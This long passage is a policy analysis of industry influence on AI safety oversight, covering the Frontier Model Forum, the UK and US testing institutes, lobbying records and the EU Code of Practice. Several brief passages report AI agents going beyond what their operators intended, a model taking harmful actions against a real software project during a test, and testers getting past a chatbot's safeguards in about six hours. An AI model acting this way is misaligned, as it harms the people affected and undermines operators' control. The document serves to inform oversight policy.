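The FMF's standards require little of members after they join, so the forum had little to enforce and, as far as the public record shows, members have mostly complied. Its entry criteria don't stop members from later weakening their published guidelines. The criteria do call for internal reviews that can hold up a release, but the Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without senior executives' agreement, and it noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's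 Safety Advisory Group. Neither arrangement clearly breaks the FMF's rule, which doesn't require reviewers to be independent of the chief executive.

The FMF receives safety information from its members. Anthropic committed in its framework to share information about worrying weapons-related capabilities with organisations such as the FMF, and Amazon's framework describes exchanging threat patterns through the FMF. Such exchanges can help companies defend their models against misuse, but the FMF can't tell from them whether a member has kept its promises.

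In a 2025 publication that SaferAI cites, the FMF observed that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for its change. The publication suggests that the FMF foresaw the problem and had no remedy to offer beyond discussion, though it doesn't show that the FMF encouraged any company to retreat from its commitments.

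Critics can reasonably conclude that a forum without sanctions can't hold its members to their promises. All four FMF members in the index weakened their pause pledges, which fall under the subject the FMF has published on most. Supporters can reply that the retreat might have gone further without the FMF, and the index provides some evidence for this. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, four were FMF members. OpenAI's grade fell, Meta's rose, and the other two members' grades stayed the same. Among the four non-members, the grades of xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and Alibaba's stayed the same.

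That difference is small and has other possible causes. Between the editions, the institute added two indicators and a new expert, and for the first time xAI did not answer its survey. The leading American companies were also preparing for new laws in California and Europe, which would have discouraged a full retreat whether or not the FMF existed.

Anthropic's own explanation is harder for supporters to answer. The company said it dropped its promise because of what its competitors were doing. By then it had sat on the FMF's board with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for about two and a half years. The FMF could not have removed the competitive pressure entirely, because xAI and the Chinese developers were not members. But Anthropic would have had a weaker case for dropping the promise if the FMF had given it good reason to expect restraint from the rivals on the board.

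## Do governments depend on industry for technical knowledge?

Supporters of industry safety bodies often say that governments need them because officials know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them. Officials do know less, and a company can decide which officials learn more by choosing who gets access to its models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear it could exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The American agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks later, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

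### What developers know and officials don't

An official who wants to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's network needs access to the model, preferably before release and without the safeguards that make it refuse. The official also needs details of its training, because a model that has already seen a test's questions can score well without having the skill being tested. The developer has run its own tests and knows which ones went badly. Someone also has to design new tests and interpret the results, and most people with those skills are employed by companies.

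Developers have technical knowledge about their models that governments lack. UK AISI gets models from companies but, The New York Times reports, no information about how the companies train them. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on the test used to evaluate it (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*).

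Much of this secrecy is for ordinary commercial reasons, since rivals would like the same information, but it leaves policymakers poorly informed. IFP describes the briefings policymakers receive as infrequent and "high-level and sanitized", and says many important questions go unanswered because nobody in government has the resources to work on them.

### Staff, pay and budgets

| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI |
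|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million (about $80 million) |
| Technical staff | Room for about 40 (estimate) | More than 100 |
| Top of the usual pay range | $195,200 | £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| Legal right to demand a model | No | No |

The British budget comes from DSIT (2025), the government department responsible for the institute, and the staff figure from the annual report DSIT published for 2025–26. The American estimate divides CAISI's $15 million by the $350,000 that IFP allows for each technical employee, including overheads. The true number is probably lower, because this calculation leaves no money for contractors or extra computing power.

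Developers generally don't publish what they spend on safety testing, so pay is the easiest comparison. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI could hire ten engineers with its money from Congress and UK AISI could hire about 80 with its budget, but neither would have anything left to run the tests. Both agencies can pay some senior people more than the usual maximum, but Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million.

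Low pay hasn't stopped Britain from recruiting. Many of UK AISI's staff chose what some of them call a "tour of duty" over multimillion-dollar offers. The American shortage is therefore partly a political choice. IFP calculates that CAISI, the American testing body, would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on UK AISI.

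Several people in Washington want to give CAISI more funding, though far less than that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI needed resources to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's estimate is $84 million.

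Government budgeting and contracting are also slower than AI development. The White House prepared its request of $27 million for 2027 before Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. In February 2025 CAISI's predecessor announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and their first test appeared 20 months later.

UK AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, because the result depends on how much computing power the tester uses (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An agency that can't afford the full test has to accept a weaker one or rely on the developer's.

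### Who decides what governments see

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or no safeguards under these agreements, which apparently leaves the choice to the companies.

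That July, Tabassi, Vinh Nguyen and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access to their models at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. A developer that disliked one evaluation could refuse the next, and the testers presumably know this. UK AISI also relies on companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to unreleased models has been under threat.

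Governments can put pressure on companies even without a right to inspect them. According to Thomas, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted the restriction after informal negotiations. But officials can have the power to block a model without knowing what it can do.

An executive order of June 2026 added a classified test of models' cyber abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers that choose to take part for up to 30 days' access to those models before they release them to selected partners. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the NSA director also decides when to share the assessments with developers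 and researchers. The agency therefore controls much of what anyone else learns.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) offers governments a different kind of knowledge through technical reports that explain how companies approach testing in general. Any official can read these reports without signing anything, but the member companies help write them and can easily leave out a finding that would embarrass one of them. Officials can ask about omissions at workshops, though the companies still choose what to answer.

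Companies have less control over people who leave for government jobs. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief scientist and research director have both led research teams, between them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Such people know which questions to ask companies, even though confidentiality agreements may stop them from repeating secrets.

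They can also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Others have moved from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. An official who hopes for a job like that has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

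In one such case, the US government seems to have given up the expertise. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI and replaced him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

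Companies and governments also work together in consortia and joint projects. The UK government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft are helping to fund UK AISI's Alignment Project, alongside Canadian and Australian public bodies. The project supports research on making models behave as intended. Projects like this can bring officials closer to company researchers, but taking part gives a government no right to see a model or a test result, and each company decides what to contribute.

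### Did company input make government tests better?

The best-documented example is DualChem, a test from CAISI's partnership with Scale. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

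This made the government's testing stricter. Existing tests had focused on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without getting better at judging ambiguous ones. Scale kept the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so in this case the company didn't decide which risk officials would examine. However, no model has to pass DualChem.

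Scale also differs from the companies that run the FMF. It builds tests for public and private customers, and its head of policy told FedScoop that it could easily build more in any field the government cares about. A company that sells tests has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, whereas a developer would rather its own model did well. DualChem shows that governments can benefit from outside expertise, but it offers little evidence about the value of advice from the companies being tested.

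There seems to be no equally clear case of a government adopting a specific point from an FMF report in a test or guideline. The reports may have influenced officials who never cited them, but then nobody can say whether they made the guidance stricter, more workable or weaker. This is a significant gap in the evidence, because the FMF's supporters credit it with informing governments.

Developers had a part in the creation of UK AISI. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing even faster than they had expected. Even so, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reports. Its testers got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems.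 Developers therefore get technical knowledge from government too, and would lose some of that knowledge if they shut the institute out.

### How accurate information can still mislead

Officials can end up with a distorted picture even if everything companies tell them is true. Suppose a regulator worries about ten risks but can test for only three. Developers have good data on four of the ten and share it honestly. The regulator sensibly picks three of those four, because it can see how to test for them. Over the next few years it hires specialists in those three risks and refines its tests for them, while the other seven get no attention.

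Companies may also have influenced which subjects governments test. UK AISI works on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The first two are also prominent in developers' safety frameworks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the public wouldn't trust an oversight body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. But the overlap with developers' frameworks doesn't prove that companies chose the institute's subjects. Intelligence agencies had their own reasons to worry about weapons and hacking, and the institute's work on manipulation included a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

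In the United States, the government seems to be mainly responsible for narrowing the scope of testing. Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, told Klonick that the testing developers currently do with the White House covers only cybersecurity. A model that passes could still be dangerous in other ways. Tabassi worries that when a tester announces that a model has passed, the public will take that to mean the model is safe.

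She also noted that a developer who knows the threshold can test in private and submit a model only when it is sure to pass. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. If the developer privately tries five dangerous versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The official result would be genuine, but a regulator who saw only that result would badly underestimate the danger.

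### Findings that developers would not welcome

UK AISI needs AI companies' cooperation, but this does not seem to have made it unwilling to criticise them. In October 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions against a real software project during a test that July. The finding was awkward for both Anthropic and the institute, which ran the test.

British ministers also use the institute's own measurements. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement to Parliament, reported UK AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also described several cases over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Some of those reports came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so for those incidents the minister still depended on what the companies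 chose to disclose.

The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so a few critical publications can't show how much it holds back. Secrecy is sensible for findings such as a working method for extracting weapons instructions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute treats companies more gently in public than in private.

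CAISI has also published unwelcome findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That was an easier test of its independence, because CAISI didn't need permission from DeepSeek, whose models are free to download, and the criticism suited American policy.

By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House in June, asking it to let the work continue after reports that it had ordered CAISI to stop. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also planned to move three senior officials there, according to a report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

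Some critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The public record doesn't show that developers asked for the silence, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more support. Whatever the reason, Americans outside government now have to rely more on what companies publish about themselves.

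### Ways to depend less on developers

Britain may soon have a legal right of access to AI companies instead of relying on their goodwill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Developers could then no longer avoid a test by declining it. But they might volunteer less once the law specified what they had to hand over, and British testers benefit from working with company engineers to fix flaws. An agency also needs enough specialists to make good use of a right of access.

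Outside evaluators could supply some of those specialists. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the NSA's classified assessments. These centres already work for defence agencies and have secure facilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Another assessor would take more time and money, and the government would still make the final decision.

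Independent funding matters because an evaluator that depends on developers' money has a reason to please them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not want AI companies to fund the work of defining what counts as safe, though companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas suggests that an industry regulator could charge the firms that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would spread the cost beyond a few developers, but three large providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also members of the FMF.

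IFP supports creating a foundation that could accept donations from companies and philanthropies for projects such as fellowships at CAISI. That might bring in experts faster than Congress would, but it would let developers help pay for the agency that tests them. Congress could avoid this conflict of interest by providing the money itself; IFP's figure of $84 million a year is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

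## Do these bodies lobby?

When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched in 2023, Fortune suggested in a headline that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby" (Confino). A year later the FMF described its goal as "to inform and educate, not to lobby". Its public record since then mostly fits that description. It sent at least five comments to US agencies between September 2024 and March 2026, and asked for very little in them that would obviously help its members. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came closer to ordinary lobbying when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

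### What the FMF asked US agencies for

The five comments contain 28 requests, counting each numbered or separately headed recommendation as one. A request is "stricter" here if it would make official guidance more demanding for developers, and "looser" if it would make the guidance less demanding.

| Date | Recipient and subject | Stricter | Looser | No clear direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIST, draft guidance on the misuse of AI models | 0 | 1 | 3 |
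| December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), chemical and biological AI models | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| March 2025 | White House, AI Action Plan | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| September 2025 | NIST, outline of a standard for testing AI | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| March 2026 | CAISI, security of AI agents | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 26 |

In its comments, the FMF never asked for more time, and it neither requested nor opposed a binding rule. This is unsurprising in the four comments to NIST and its units, which write voluntary guidance. The White House consultation is more informative because the FMF could have raised almost any subject there. In *FMF Response* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for investment in the science of testing, work on international standards, and more national security testing by government. It supported "voluntary" evaluations, so companies would still choose whether to take part.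 But the FMF probably did not want to keep officials ignorant, since it asked for better-equipped government testers.

The one request for looser guidance concerned disclosure. NIST's draft advised developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) asked for more about the "potential pitfalls of excessive transparency in model evaluations". Its reasons were sound, since published test questions can end up in a model's training data and operational details can help attackers. But the FMF suggested publishing only some of the material and didn't say who, if anyone, should check the rest.

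The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association, asked the government to label practices in the same draft "aspirational" where it could not give technical guidance on them. Companies could then have ignored those practices without much embarrassment. The FMF also thought the science was immature, but concluded only that best practices should change as knowledge improves.

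In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) made the stricter request, that the standard set out how developers should find and involve subject experts, such as virologists with laboratory experience. It also asked NIST to write separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, draw on the FMF's technical reports for it, and feed the result into the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Four of the comment's five endnotes cite only FMF publications.

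It is unclear whether these requests would make rules stricter or looser, but they could be worth a lot to the members. If NIST and then ISO took up the FMF's reports, practices that six companies had agreed among themselves would become an international standard. The public might also benefit if the practices are good. Counting requests for stricter and looser rules doesn't measure this kind of influence.

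Another request is hard to classify. In both comments to NIST, the FMF asked for more on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose a novice succeeds at a dangerous task 30 percent of the time with a search engine and 35 percent with a new model, a marginal risk of 5 points. If the next developer compares its model with that one, it can raise the rate to 40 percent and again report 5 points. After ten such releases, novices would succeed 80 percent of the time, though no developer would have reported an increase of more than 5 points.

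The FMF did not propose such repeated comparisons, and it said that absolute risk may be the better measure for harms such as bias. Some comparison with existing tools is necessary, since a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. Even if both requests count as looser, only three out of 28 do.

The two remaining comments are almost entirely technical. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024) lists research priorities, such as how a chatbot might help someone use a specialised biology model. The Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) asks for research and guidance on AI agents, including on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. It calls this weakness "currently unsolved", although the Forum represents companies that sell agents.

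More than 80 organisations and individuals replied to the same request. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a leading theme was that NIST should extend existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft, both FMF members, took that view in their own replies. The FMF took no position on a new regime, but it told CAISI that traditional security methods were not enough for agents.

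### How much comments matter

Commenters often cite their own work in these consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI, using language models to extract the evidence cited. It found self-citation in every group, although a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of it. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

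Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators by controlling their information. But their study covers what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. They also review a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

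### The testimony to Congress

In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF's director promised to refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then made several recommendations, including that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. One existing channel is the FMF's own, which had been on the agenda of a government workshop three weeks earlier, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

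Meserole also asked for guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law, and for clarity about when information they volunteer to agencies could become public. He told the subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail without action on "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on large volumes of output from a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms.

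There is a security argument for each of these. A model trained this way can acquire another model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. But the FMF's members also lose business when a rival copies their models cheaply. Meserole cited documents by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as evidence of the general danger of distillation, and all three companies have a commercial interest in stopping it. His requests were still mild by the standards of lobbying, since he did not endorse a bill or ask Congress to weaken a legal duty.

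Google sent its own witness, Sandra Joyce of its threat intelligence group, to the same hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Google evidently did not rely on the FMF to speak for it.

### At the international summits

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and all its members took part in the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The companies themselves signed the Seoul commitments, and the FMF then set up a group to work out what a safety framework should contain before the Paris summit in February 2025. The FMF was also a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium and took part in a meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These activities gave it regular contact with officials, which is valuable even to an organisation that doesn't ask them for anything.

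Its visible role at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 was smaller. Meserole gave the closing remarks at an event on monitoring AI agents, where a Singaporean minister and staff from Microsoft and Google DeepMind also spoke, according to the Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. Companies at the summit backed voluntary commitments that promoted inclusive, multilingual and privacy-focused AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026).

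Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described a shift in the global agenda from safety towards adoption and development. The shift suits companies that sell AI, but it is poor evidence of the FMF's influence because the biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats that the FMF mainly works on had moved down the agenda.

### Disclosure records and members' own lobbying

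The FMF appears to have an entry in the EU Transparency Register, since Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, cites the register as its source for the FMF's web address. The register covers more kinds of efforts to influence policy than American disclosure law does, so an entry would be compatible with the FMF's promise not to lobby in the narrow sense. It would be in tension with a claim that the FMF does no lobbying of any kind.

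An entry for the FMF in the American lobbying register would contradict its denial that it lobbies, but the lack of one would not confirm the denial, because the FMF's comments and testimony are exempt.

The FMF has little money to lobby with. It spent $1.03 million on all its activities in 2024, about half of its revenue, according to tax data published by Siviq. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) lists 173 companies and associations, from all industries, that each declare spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying the EU. At 2024 exchange rates, the FMF would have fallen just short of that threshold even if all $1.03 million had gone to EU lobbying.

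The wider industry spends far more on lobbying than these bodies do. Digital companies and their associations declared €151 million in EU lobbying spending in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The figures come from two groups that campaign against corporate influence but took them from the industry's own declarations.

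In the United States, AI lobbyists are easier to count than AI lobbying money, because a company reports one total for all the subjects it lobbies on. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted lobbyists whose disclosures from 2020 to 2025 mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier studied similar filings and concluded that big technology companies dominate the flow of information to congressional staff, but warned that "disclosure does not equal honesty".

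Campaigners for stricter rules hire lobbyists too. The law firm Holland & Knight has represented both the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the industry, and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

Political donations from people and companies in the FMF have gone to opposing sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political action committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes much state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal, so they don't establish OpenAI's official position, but OpenAI itself asked for relief from state AI laws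 in its reply to the White House consultation of March 2025. The FMF did not mention state laws in its reply.

### How experts think companies influence AI policy

The most detailed study of these methods is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

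| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: dealing with policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: using the prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing journalists and their outlets | 7 |

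As far as public documents show, the FMF does little of the private advocacy that the experts described. Agenda-setting is a better description of its work. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. The FMF exists largely to produce such a consensus, and it told NIST that its advice rested on "areas of consensus" it had found. Its members influence policy without making any requests if officials adopt the FMF's vocabulary and list of risks.

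But agenda-setting is hard to distinguish from providing useful information. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of new models were not a sudden jump. Researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best model would score 87 percent on a software engineering test a year later, and Anthropic's Mythos scored 93 percent. Meserole called this a "wake-up call" for officials whom the models had surprised, though a legislator could also take it as a reason to stay calm.

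The numbers in the table show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, but not how often companies use it or whether it has changed a law. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some answers. They found some of the experts through referrals and contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviews took place before the FMF sent any of its five comments, so they provide no evidence about whether those comments had any effect.

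Most of the experts interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation, and people who disagree about those goals will also disagree about whether capture has happened.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, found that companies' dominant arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is "red tape", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The FMF made neither argument in its five comments.

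### Front, clean hands or disagreement?

Only one of the FMF's 28 requests clearly resembles those of a trade association, which would call for weaker duties, delay and less disclosure. If the FMF were a front, passing off its members' political wishes as neutral safety advice, more of its requests should look like this. The FMF also admitted that a serious flaw in its members' products had no solution, and it asked for more government testing.

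A lobbying front might behave like this for years to earn officials' trust. It might also make its real requests in private, so they wouldn't appear in its public comments. The tobacco industry's research committee looked respectable until lawsuits exposed its internal papers, and nobody has published comparable papers from the FMF. The best public evidence that the FMF is a front is the request that NIST build on the FMF's own reports, together with the June testimony, but both also have plausible safety reasons.

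A second explanation is that the members keep the FMF out of lobbying and lobby through other channels. If so, the companies should lobby heavily on subjects the FMF avoids, and the FMF should guard its reputation for neutrality. The record fits both predictions. Meserole told Congress that he was refraining from lobbying because it was important to maintain trusted channels through which the industry could share information with policymakers and the public.

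However, companies that only wanted a technical body would divide the work in the same way. The arrangement deserves criticism if the members' lobbyists use the FMF's reputation to lobby, for instance by telling legislators that its work makes a law unnecessary. Evidence of that would have to come from the lobbyists' letters and meetings, because the FMF's comments contain no such argument.

The third explanation is that the members disagree too much about law for the FMF to take sides. Each company has a board seat, so the FMF can most easily speak where all six agree. If this explanation is right, the FMF would stay silent on state regulation, on which OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different positions, but would speak on legal and commercial questions where the members' interests coincide. It has said nothing about state regulation in these documents.

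In the June testimony, Meserole raised antitrust guidance and distillation, which an organisation that stayed out of policy on principle would probably have left out. Every member would benefit from clearer antitrust rules and protection from copying. Disagreement among members therefore explains the FMF's choice of subjects better than a strict rule against policy advice does.

Disagreement among members can't fully explain the FMF's restraint, because they probably agree on some matters it leaves alone. All six would presumably like cheap electricity for their data centres, but the FMF did not ask the White House for it. Its narrow mandate and its policy against lobbying seem to limit its requests somewhat. The case for calling it a front would be much stronger if it made requests like that, which would help all its members and have little to do with safety. Its position on distillation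 comes closest so far, but distillation does pose a real security risk.

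## How much did industry shape the EU Code of Practice?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a good place to look for industry influence because its drafters published three drafts, with notes on the changes people had requested. Anyone can therefore check which safety measures became weaker during drafting and, often, who had wanted that. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which ran from September 2024 until the European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

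### What signing the Code does

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. The Code describes one way, in separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would need it, according to a statement from its expert drafters published with it.

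A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, and has to show that its own methods are good enough. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Commentators disagree about how much legal protection a signature gives. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that a company following the Code is obeying the law. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's guide, says they do not. The preambles to the drafts support the law firm's view, stating that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, so companies had good reason to care about the wording.

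### How providers took part in the drafting

The AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the proposal to grade companies' safety frameworks from A to F. The chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, covering its assessment, technical reduction and governance.

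About 1,000 people and organisations took part. The drafters received 427 submissions before they started writing, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some observers praised this openness but thought the speed and the technical detail kept people out.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that this had given the companies an unfair advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the organisers invited 15 US companies, nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said these organisations never received the promised minutes.

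In the meetings open to everyone, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, and they reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

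The campaigners based these claims on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. They don't say how many insiders they interviewed, and some were anonymous. The lobby papers are stronger evidence. Both companies asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the list of optional risks. The campaigners concluded that the two rivals had coordinated, although both may have copied a trade association's text.

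The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. This gave them less influence than writing the text would have, but someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

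The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had used "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to accept, because the drafts list provider workshops as part of the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence when he told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which civil society got a role that the AI Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

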